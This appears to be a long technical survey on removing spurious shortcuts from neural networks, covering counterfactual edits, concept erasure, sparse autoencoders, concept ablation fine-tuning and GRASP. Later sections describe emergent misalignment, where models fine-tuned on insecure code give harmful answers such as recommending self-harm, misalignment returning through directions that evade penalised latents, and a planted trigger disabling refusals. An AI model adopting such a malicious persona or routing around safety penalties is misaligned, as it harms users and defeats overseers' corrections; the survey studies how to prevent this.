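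Without fine-tuning, the gain on occupations was much smaller, from 0.762 to 0.792. These models relied little on gender to begin with, since they scored only 0.814 even when gender pointed to the right answer. On maths, the same models scored 0.113 without edits because their answers tended to match the user's opinion, which was usually wrong in the test. Averaging raised this to 0.609, which is still poor because removing the user's opinion does not make a small model able to check a proof.

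The method lowers scores when the correlation remains useful. On test data with the same correlations as the training data, the scores of models fine-tuned on all tokens fell from 0.988 without edits to 0.921 with selected weights on occupations, and from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths.

A simpler correction sometimes did as well. It divides the model's probabilities by its average probabilities for short texts that have the same shortcut value but reveal nothing about the label, such as men's biographies that do not mention work. This reached 0.933 on occupations after training on all tokens, but only 0.111 on maths.

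### Does the editor change anything else?

In the maths task, software can replace the opinion exactly. Editing a biography is harder, and language models make unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences for reward models. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. The reward model scored one such review −7.6 before the edit and −5.6 after it, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points if the corrections were ignored.

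Their remedy is to edit twice. GPT-4o rewrites the new review so that it begins with a vowel again, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions instead of comparing one with the original. Neither version has typing errors, and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. The unwanted changes cancel out on average if they do not depend on the direction of the edit and if they add the same amount to the score whatever the attribute's value. An editor that adds material to make an answer more helpful but deletes nothing to make it less helpful would break the first condition.

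For several leading reward models, the double edit gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent preference for length may come from other differences between long and short answers.

Removing a feature also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated simple rewrites of answers 9.4 out of 10 when the task was to add a feature and 8.0 when it was to remove one. The paper's evidence-guided method raised these scores to 9.6 and 9.3. Because a language model gave the ratings, they may not reflect faults that editors and judges share.

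Matton and colleagues edited biographies with Claude Opus, checked the edits with Claude Sonnet as a judge and five automatic tests, and discarded those that failed. They included equal numbers of edited biographies from the two occupations in the training data, which helps prevent traces of editing from becoming a new shortcut.

The occupation test still favours the method. Few paralegals in the original data were men, so the researchers used the same editor to create the reversed test set. At least 456 of its 582 biographies describe a person whose gender the editor had changed. The editor replaced pronouns, names, titles and gendered nouns, but left any signs of gender in the description of the work. For most of the "male" paralegals, these signs still pointed to a woman, and therefore to the correct label, so a model that relied on them would have benefited. The result of 0.930 is good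 evidence that averaging removes the effect of explicit gender words, but not that it removes the effect of gender altogether.

### Unknown shortcuts and relevant features

Averaging over edits requires someone to name the shortcut and its possible values. The automated searches could supply these, and the method of Arcuschin and colleagues already produces the instructions an editor needs to add or remove each concept. Matton and colleagues suggest combining automated search with averaging as future work. Shortcuts that nobody has found would still influence the model's output. But averaging does not change the model's parameters, so unlike training with an incomplete mask, it cannot make the model rely more on the remaining shortcuts.

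The theory also assumes that gender and the description of the work are independent within each occupation. Real biographies violate this, since female nurses are more likely than male ones to be midwives. Changing the gender in a midwife's biography produces a text that was rare or absent in the training data, and the model's prediction for it may not follow the formula.

Finally, the shortcut must be irrelevant to the correct label. Averaging with fixed weights over versions of a sentence with and without "not" would give both versions the same answer, and so would masking the word.

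## Can the mask be placed inside the model's representations?

A mask over words has one entry per word, so it can't remove the gender that "midwife" indicates without also removing the occupation. Inside a language model, the word becomes a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. If the model represents gender and occupation separately in this vector, a developer could mask the gender and keep the occupation.

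### Concepts as directions

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each concept has its own direction, a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·x measures how much of the concept a representation x contains. In a two-dimensional example, (1, 0) could be the direction for nursing and (0, 1) the direction for being a woman. A female nurse's biography might have the representation (2, 1) and a male nurse's (2, −1). Setting the second number to zero would remove the gender and keep the occupation.

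*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The evidence favours the weak version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists experiments in which a single direction predicted sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal, and moving a representation along such a direction changed the model's behaviour accordingly. But it calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer-based language models. For instance, models represent the days of the week on a circle. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the direction that best indicates a distribution's mean rotates as the mean changes. Writing style may therefore not have a clear direction, even if gender does.

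Directions also overlap. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and researchers generally assume that language models represent many more concepts than that. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) therefore predicts that the directions are only nearly perpendicular, which allows many more of them to fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a model can store as directions, and still read out linearly, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But because the directions overlap, editing one also changes many others slightly.

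Some pairs of features overlap almost completely. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When two of the features occurred independently, 13 of 240 networks placed them in nearly opposite directions. When the researchers made the two occur together much less often, up to 116 of 240 did. Features that rarely occur together can share an axis with little effect on reconstruction. Making the two occur together less often also changed how often each occurred, which may explain part of the increase.

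### Sparse autoencoders

To mask a concept, someone first has to find its direction. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies a long list of candidates. It is a small network that converts a representation x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σⱼ |zⱼ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt representation. The term with λ keeps most of the numbers at zero. Each position j in the list is a *latent* with its own direction, and x̂ is essentially the sum of these directions weighted by the numbers zⱼ. People interpret a latent by reading the texts that give it the highest values. This can be a lot of reading, since even the smallest SAEs that Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used have more than 60,000 latents.

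Latents could solve the problem with "midwife", because one word can activate several of them. If the word activates one latent for women and another for childbirth, a developer can switch off the one for women and keep the other.

The evidence that latents correspond to recognisable concepts is fairly good but incomplete. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues (2024), crowdworkers rated latents from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, as much easier to interpret than its neurons. When the model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", fewer than 100 components explained most of its performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. However, those components included error terms, the differences between x and x̂, which nobody can interpret. Removing the error terms from the main representations passed between layers severely damaged performance.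 A shortcut could therefore survive in the part of a representation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

### Erasing a direction

The simplest mask on a representation is one step of null-space projection:

x′ = x − (v·x) v

Removing the part of x along v also shortens any other direction that overlaps with v. If the task needs a direction u whose cosine with v is ρ, the fraction of u's length that remains is √(1 − ρ²). For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, and the projection turns u into (0, 0.8), which has 0.8 of its original length. With a cosine of 0.9, only 0.44 would remain, and with a cosine of 1 or −1, nothing would remain.

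u can still be useful after losing a fifth of its length, since a later layer can multiply what is left by 1.25. A different projection, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.75x₂, x₂), makes that step unnecessary because it reduces v to zero and leaves u unchanged. Mathematicians call such a projection *oblique* because it moves vectors at a slant to the line where they end up. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that removes v and preserves u must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 here and 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9. This stretching also amplifies noise. If u and v lie on the same axis, no such map exists. In Samanta and colleagues' networks with opposite features, erasing one feature more than doubled the error on the other, from 0.020 to between 0.044 and 0.046.

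Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit that defeats every linear classifier. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. To hide gender from them, it is enough to make the average for women equal the average for men. The edit is

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − x̄)

where x̄ is the overall average. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, Q picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes a single dimension, whereas Joshi, Pan and He needed about 300 rounds of null-space projection to erase word overlap. It is usually an oblique projection. Belrose and colleagues also applied it to every layer of a language model in turn.

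The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the representations of women are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and those of men are (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing, but a classifier that squares the first number can separate them perfectly. In practice, the method seems to work better for concepts that dominate the representation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used it to remove the source or language of a document from its embedding, and found larger improvements when the concept lay along a direction of large variation.

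### Protecting the task

LEACE keeps the edit small but uses no information about the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement that the edit preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label. Its method, SPLICE, removes the concept linearly and preserves this covariance with the smallest possible change, provided that the task and the concept do not share a direction.

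The SPLICE paper also proves that LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited representations without weight decay or a similar penalty. The choice between them matters if the new classifier is trained with such a penalty or if the original last layer is kept, as it usually is with a large language model.

Holsteg and colleagues tested this on Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", which the model could continue with "he" or "she". Each occupation had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

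| Model | Stereotype: original → LEACE, SPLICE | Fact: original → LEACE, SPLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 → 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71 → 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 → 0.88, 0.81 | 20.2 → 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 → 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02 → 7.68, 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype's influence and even reversed it slightly. SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE, but raised it well above the original in the Llama 2 models and lowered it in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve behaviour. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails when applied to the middle layers.

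### When the direction contains something else

A common objection to all these methods is that a probe for gender may pick up whatever correlates with gender. In a small invented example, the representation is (y, z), where y is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor, and z is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. There are as many nurses as professors, 90% of the nurses are women, and 90% of the professors are men. The average representation is then (0.8, 1) for women and (−0.8, −1) for men. The difference between these averages, (1.6, 2), mixes occupation with gender, although the direction for gender alone is (0, 1).

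To make the averages equal, a linear eraser has to remove the direction (0.8, 1). The only information that remains is y − 0.8z:

| Person | y − 0.8z |
|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1.8 |
| Male professor | −0.2 |
| Female professor | −1.8 |

In the training data, the average of this number is zero for both genders, as the theorem implies. In a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of people, the average is −0.8 for women and 0.8 for men, so a linear classifier can detect gender again. The eraser has overcorrected, and its guarantee does not hold on the balanced data, where someone worried about shortcuts would need it.

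The remedy is to compare women and men in the same occupation. The difference between female and male nurses is (0, 2), which contains only gender. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) applies the same principle by fitting a separate LEACE eraser for each label, though it concerns data transmission rather than language models. Counterfactual edits can also work, since the two versions of a text should differ only in the shortcut. If the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, comparing within an occupation requires such edits or other data.

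### A gradient penalty on a direction

Erasure removes information, while Ross and colleagues' penalty leaves the information in place and trains the model not to respond to it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, moved this penalty into the representations of image classifiers. Their term is

(h · ∇ₐf)²

where a is the representation at a chosen layer, ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to it, and h is the shortcut's direction. The mask of Ross and colleagues selects certain pixels of the gradient, and h selects one direction of it. The penalty is zero if a small movement along h does not affect the output. Annotators only have to say whether an image contains the shortcut, not where. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen during training, so that the direction does not move.

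This makes it possible to treat shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin photographs, and put timestamps on pictures of one class in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In celebrity photographs, shirt collars were a naturally occurring shortcut for non-blond hair. The table gives the percent accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on images with the shortcut. "Projection" sets the component along h to its average in clean images when the model is used.

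| Shortcut | Plain | Pixel gradient penalty | Projection | Penalty on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| Hidden message | 34.9 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| Timestamp | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Collar | 82.8 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 92.6 |

The pixel penalty could not help with brightness because the mask had to cover the whole image. Projection reduced the collar classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.7% to 56.6%. The penalty on h was best or tied for best with all three networks tested, although it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images by four or five points. It lengthened training by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

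It can also apply to a single class. A model can learn to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench (a fish) and still use similar cues to recognise a digital clock. This comes closer to handling a necessary feature than any pixel mask does, because a concept can be irrelevant to one answer and relevant to another.

Success depended heavily on the choice of direction h. Researchers often train a linear classifier to detect the concept and use its weights as h. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding the shortcut to images and measuring how the representation moved. For VGG-16, the classifiers' weights had a cosine similarity of less than 0.6 with the average movement, while a direction computed from covariances had more than 0.9. To see why the weights can differ from the movement, suppose the representation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise. The concept moves the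 representation along (1, 0), but the best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise.

For a concept with two values, however, the covariance direction is the difference between the two averages, so it has the fault described above whenever the concept correlates with the label. The better choice depends on whether noise or correlation is the larger problem in the data.

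Like Ross and colleagues' original penalty, this one measures the gradient only at the training examples, so the output could still change farther from them along h. A version of R4 could check a whole range of movements along h, which would avoid the difficulty of defining a neighbourhood for a text. But a vector in that range might not correspond to any text. Dreyer and colleagues' evidence also comes entirely from image classifiers.

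### Switching off features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues built a mask from SAE latents with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's representations of biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender and occupation matched perfectly. They then selected the 67 latents they estimated to affect the classifier's accuracy most. After reading the texts that activated each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to occupation and set them to zero.

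The table gives results in percent on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column measures how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
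| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the gender latents turned off, taught it to predict occupation instead of using the shortcut. It performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Group weighting could not have achieved this, because two of the four groups had no examples. Latents chosen by human judgement also worked at least as well as those chosen using gender labels. But the researchers had designed the data and knew what the shortcut was, and they had only 67 features from a tiny model to read.

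Later work reduces the labour. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT and used it to grade SAEs by the share of lost accuracy recovered by switching off latents. For the figures above, that share is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds the influential latents by fitting a sparse linear model. On the biographies, it needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, particularly for large models. People still picked out the gender-related features.

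A small labelled set can identify which latents to switch off, so nobody has to interpret them by hand. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the next-to-last layer of image classifiers and used a small labelled set to measure how strongly each latent correlated with the shortcut's presence. They then switched off the 1% of latents with the highest correlations, without changing the classifier itself. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy with that of deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer, with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

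| Images and network | Plain | Reweighting | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 → 66.1 | 52.8 → 58.9 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 20.6 → 73.0 | 74.9 → 74.8 |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 → 57.0 | 41.2 → 50.3 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 78.4 → 83.4 | 83.3 → 83.6 |

With ResNet50, the method needed very few labels. With AlexNet, it did worse than reweighting in three of the four comparisons, perhaps because the SAE separated the shortcut less cleanly. The labelled sets contained equal numbers of images with and without the shortcut in each class, so the correlations reflect the shortcut rather than the label. The method worked even when all the labelled images came from one class. For skin lesions on ResNet50, using 25 benign images with a coloured patch and 25 without one raised worst-group accuracy to 74.3%.

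### Concept ablation fine-tuning

While SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) tries to stop a language model from learning it. The workshop paper *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version, and *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) later gave a fuller account.

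The researchers look for unwanted directions in two ways. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. They fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's representations from the new ones, and apply PCA to the differences. A person then reads the texts with the highest and lowest values along each direction. The second is to rank an SAE's latents and read the texts that activate the top-ranked ones. Both methods use only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to general chat prompts, so they don't need examples of correct behaviour in new situations.

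The researchers then restart the fine-tuning and project the chosen directions out of the representations at every step. After training, they remove the projection and use the model normally.

Ablating a feature during training has a different effect from ablating it afterwards. Suppose that gender g and grammar c are each 1 or −1 and always agree in training, and that ordinary fine-tuning produces the score 3.6g + 0.4c. When they disagree in a test, the gender term outweighs the grammar term and the answer is wrong. Erasing g after training leaves 0.4c, which has the right sign but gives the right answer a probability of only 60%. A larger network might not have learned c at all. If g is erased throughout training, the model has to reach the same score with c alone, so it learns 4c. This score stays the same when g is restored in the test.

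The general reason lies in the gradient. Let P be the projection that removes v, and let W be the weight matrix that receives the projected representation Px. With δ as the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W,

∂loss/∂W = δ(Px)ᵀ, and so (∂loss/∂W)v = δxᵀPv = 0

Plain gradient descent therefore leaves Wv, the layer's response to v, as it was before fine-tuning. This may not hold exactly for LoRA or for common optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight separately. The equation also implies that CAFT does not remove any reliance on v that the model acquired in pretraining.

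### Results of concept ablation fine-tuning

In the gender task, models had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically. The right pronoun matched the stereotype for the person's profession in every training example and conflicted with it in every test example. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the stereotype. Casademunt and colleagues report that CAFT with SAE latents for gender and profession eliminated the shortcut.

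The second task put two multiple-choice questions, each with its own answers, into one prompt. The questions covered topics such as sports, sentiment and grammar. The model had to learn to answer one kind and ignore the other, but in training both had the same correct choice. In the workshop version, the method succeeded in 10 of 16 combinations, and in some cases across the two tasks, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100%. One failure paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers could not find latents that separated the two concepts, which is an example of the overlap problem, since a mask in the representation can be only as precise as the directions available.

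The remaining task concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may recommend self-harm. The unwanted directions activated on text about crime, violence or secrecy. Ablating them reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models could still write insecure code. In the version presented at ICML 2026, the reported reduction is a factor of ten.

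Two comparisons suggest that the choice of concepts matters. Training on fewer examples also reduced misalignment, but CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same level of insecure coding. Ablating directions that a person had selected worked better than ablating random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

PCA did better than SAEs on insecure code but worse on the two multiple-choice tasks. The researchers concede that selecting directions takes a lot of manual work and that automated interpretation is still less reliable. They also expect examples of good behaviour, when available, to work better than CAFT on misalignment.

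Outside evaluations give CAFT more limited support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied biases that narrow training leaves in a model's representations. Projecting the relevant direction out of the middle layer during fine-tuning reduced these biases modestly, but substantial bias persisted in every model. The experiment used only one layer and a direction that no person had chosen, so it did not test CAFT at its best. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT's results on misalignment come from only two models, and that each new model requires its own SAE and human interpretation.

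Ablation also assumes that the task doesn't need the concept. A model cannot learn how "not" interacts with the rest of a sentence while the projection hides "not" from it. Projecting only the gradients, however, would leave the concept available.

### Correcting answers in clinical notes

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, October 2026) uses representations to correct a model's answers when the shortcut is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B read hospital discharge summaries and answered whether the patient had each of 16 diseases. Gender was irrelevant to all these decisions, but changing one word that gave the patient's gender changed between 9.7% (gout) and 53.5% (hypertension) of the answers, depending on the disease.

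Their method applies the model's output step to the representation at each layer, which gives a margin m, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It compares the margin at an early layer, mₑ, with the margin at the last layer, mₗ, and chooses a correction e:

- If mₑ and mₗ have opposite signs, e = 0.
- If they have the same sign and |mₗ| − |mₑ| is greater than a threshold τ, e = mₑ.
- Otherwise, e is −mₑ if mₑ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

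The margin for the written answer then changes from m to m + 2αe, where α sets the strength of the change. Suppose α and τ are both 0.5, and the margin is 1.0 at the early layer and 1.2 at the last. The growth is too small, so e = −1.0. If the margin for the written answer was 0.8, it becomes −0.2, and "yes" changes to "no". The method changes only the scores of the possible answers, not the representations.

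The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. Sakib and colleagues compared it with contrastive activation addition, which adds a concept direction to the representation, and FairSteer, which does so only when a probe detects bias. On a shared subset of the data, contrastive activation addition corrected 3 more answers than it made wrong, FairSteer corrected 19 more, and the new method corrected 146 more.

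Its effect on the shortcut was smaller. The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases. The corrections were concentrated on errors related to gender, fixing 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed and 4.9% of those that occurred with either word. Still, most of the reliance on gender remained, and a doctor who knows that gender is irrelevant has no way to include that knowledge in the method. The method also requires a fixed set of possible answers, and the tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

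### Information that returns by another route

Even a correct mask can fail if the information can take another route through the network. Samanta and colleagues trained networks to stop outputting one feature, and the output for that feature fell to near chance (AUROC 0.505). Restoring only the constant added just before the output raised it to 0.815, because the signal had merely dropped below the output's threshold. In another experiment, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature in the hidden representation (0.508), but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.718. A little added noise reduced that to 0.506, so the remaining trace was faint. These results from toy networks with 16 known features show that information can remain after a probe fails to find it, but not how often this happens in language models.

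Training makes leaks more likely because it rewards the model for finding them. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* notes that if the layers before a fixed eraser keep training, they can move the erased information into directions that the eraser does not cover. It therefore refits the eraser every five epochs. Freezing the earlier layers, as Dreyer and colleagues do, avoids the problem but limits what the model can learn.

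Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed such a detour in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice and penalised any increase in 20 SAE latents that they had linked to misalignment:

penalty = λ · Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the latent's value in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ is its value in the original model. For latents that fall as misalignment grows, the penalty applies to decreases instead. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction with hardly any extra incoherence.

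With more training passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so getting around the penalty did not depend on changing those layers. Misalignment disappeared again when the representation at the penalised layer was replaced with the original model's during answer generation. The information was therefore passing through that layer in directions outside the 20 penalised latents. A new search found more latents there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the misalignment rate lower during extended training.

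## Can training block new reliance on a feature without deleting it?

Erasing a concept such as negation can harm a model's performance on tasks that require it. An alternative is to keep what the model learned in pretraining and restrict only what fine-tuning adds.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind, called GRASP, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They tested it on political bias and on emergent misalignment, the problem that concept ablation fine-tuning had reduced. They explain both problems as shortcut learning.

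### Personas as shortcuts

The best-known case of emergent misalignment comes from a dataset of insecure code. Its makers asked GPT-4o for code with hidden, subtle vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore combines a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone concealing bad intentions). In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' account, the probability of answer y to prompt x is a sum over the personas p that the model could adopt:

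P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

A pretrained model adopts a persona that suits the prompt. Fine-tuning on the insecure code makes the malicious persona more probable for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this persona answers half of all questions harmfully and the other personas never do. If its probability rises from 0.1% to 8%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 4%.

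As evidence, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite a control experiment from the original study of emergent misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts that requested it for teaching purposes, did not become misaligned on ordinary questions. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the teaching requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The teaching prompts had limited GPT-4.1's misalignment to certain contexts but had not prevented it.

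Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Some of the reported effects may be artefacts of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but this apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the responses.

### How GRASP works

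LoRA adds an update ΔW to each weight matrix it trains. A *singular value decomposition* splits this update into simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component links an input direction v to an output direction u. If the layer's input points along v, the component adds an output along u, with strength σ. GRASP uses the largest component as its estimate of the shortcut:

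1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each updated matrix, keep u and v from the largest component and discard the update itself.
3. Start again from the pretrained model and train on the same data, replacing each gradient G with G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

Here is an invented example with 2-by-2 matrices, in which a semicolon separates the rows. Suppose the ordinary update is ΔW = [3, −0.8; 4, 0.6]. Its largest component has strength 5, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), and its other component has strength 1. In the second run, let one gradient be G = [2, 1; 1, 3]. Then

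uᵀGv = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2
G′ = [2, 1; 1, 3] − 2 · [0.6, 0; 0.8, 0] = [0.8, 1; −0.6, 3]

Now uᵀG′v = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so this training step does not change the link from v to u. If the pretrained weights already contained such a link, it stays as it was.

The restriction is narrow. Since G′v = (0.8, −0.6), the layer can still learn a new response to v, as long as the response is not along u. It can also learn to produce u in response to some other input. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, GRASP blocks one dimension out of a million, while concept ablation fine-tuning, which hides v from the layer during training, blocks 1,000.

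As with concept ablation fine-tuning, the block is exact only for plain gradient descent on the full matrix, but it was nearly complete in practice. Across the 196 matrices of one model, the component that GRASP blocks averaged 0.015 of the update's size after GRASP, compared with 0.718 after ordinary training.

### Three assumptions and two theorems

GRASP needs no labels, so something has to justify treating the largest component as the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that:

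- The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, although the strength of the push may vary.
- The task is varied, so its average push is spread about equally over r directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes database vulnerabilities, hard-coded passwords and weak cryptography.
- The shortcut surprises the pretrained model more than the task does, and therefore produces larger gradients.

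Let a be the average strength of the shortcut's push and t the total size of the task's average push. Theorem 1 says that, apart from noise that shrinks as the dataset grows,

|u·uₛ| × |v·vₛ| ≥ 1 − 2t / (a√r)

where uₛ and vₛ are the shortcut's true directions. A value of 1 means that GRASP has found them exactly. With a = 10, t = 5 and r = 25, the bound is 0.8.

According to Theorem 2, the projection then removes nearly all of the shortcut's push and at most about 1/√r (20% in this example) of the task's average push. The published proof relies on the false claim that an alignment of 0.8 leaves at most 20% of the shortcut's push. By Pythagoras's theorem, it leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%. A sharper bound in the paper's appendix, on the angles between the true and estimated directions, fixes this error and implies that at most about 16% remains.

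The theorems fail when the task dominates the update. If a is 0.5 in the example, each of the task's directions has strength 5/√25 = 1, twice that of the shortcut. The bound in Theorem 1 becomes −3, which restricts nothing. GRASP would then block part of the task and leave the shortcut unblocked.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the empty bound "a feature, not a bug", because the method identifies only dominant factors. But the algorithm always blocks the largest component, whatever it represents. They suggest inspecting the components and judging whether they are worth removing, which brings back some of the human work the method was meant to avoid.

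Other studies show that large components often represent intended learning. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that the largest components of fine-tuning updates correspond to many kinds of newly acquired behaviour. In ordinary instruction-tuned models, these included mathematical problem solving and the use of emoji. In a model with a planted trigger phrase that switched off its refusals, the direction the paper highlights as separating prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth in its matrix, not the first. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), the leading directions of a model fine-tuned on pictures of flowers represented concepts such as "alpine flowers".

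The theory also treats the update as a sum of gradients that do not change during training. But the gradients from a shortcut shrink once the model has learned it, so a shortcut with large initial gradients may not end up as the largest component of the update.

### What GRASP achieved

In the largest experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, then gave 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers by two counts, a strict one that includes only coherent answers and a looser one that includes answers whether or not they are coherent. The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 new coding prompts. A higher task score is better because the training was supposed to teach the model to write insecure code.

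| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned, strict | Misaligned, looser | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 2 | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, PCA | – | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, SAE | – | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction | 2 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

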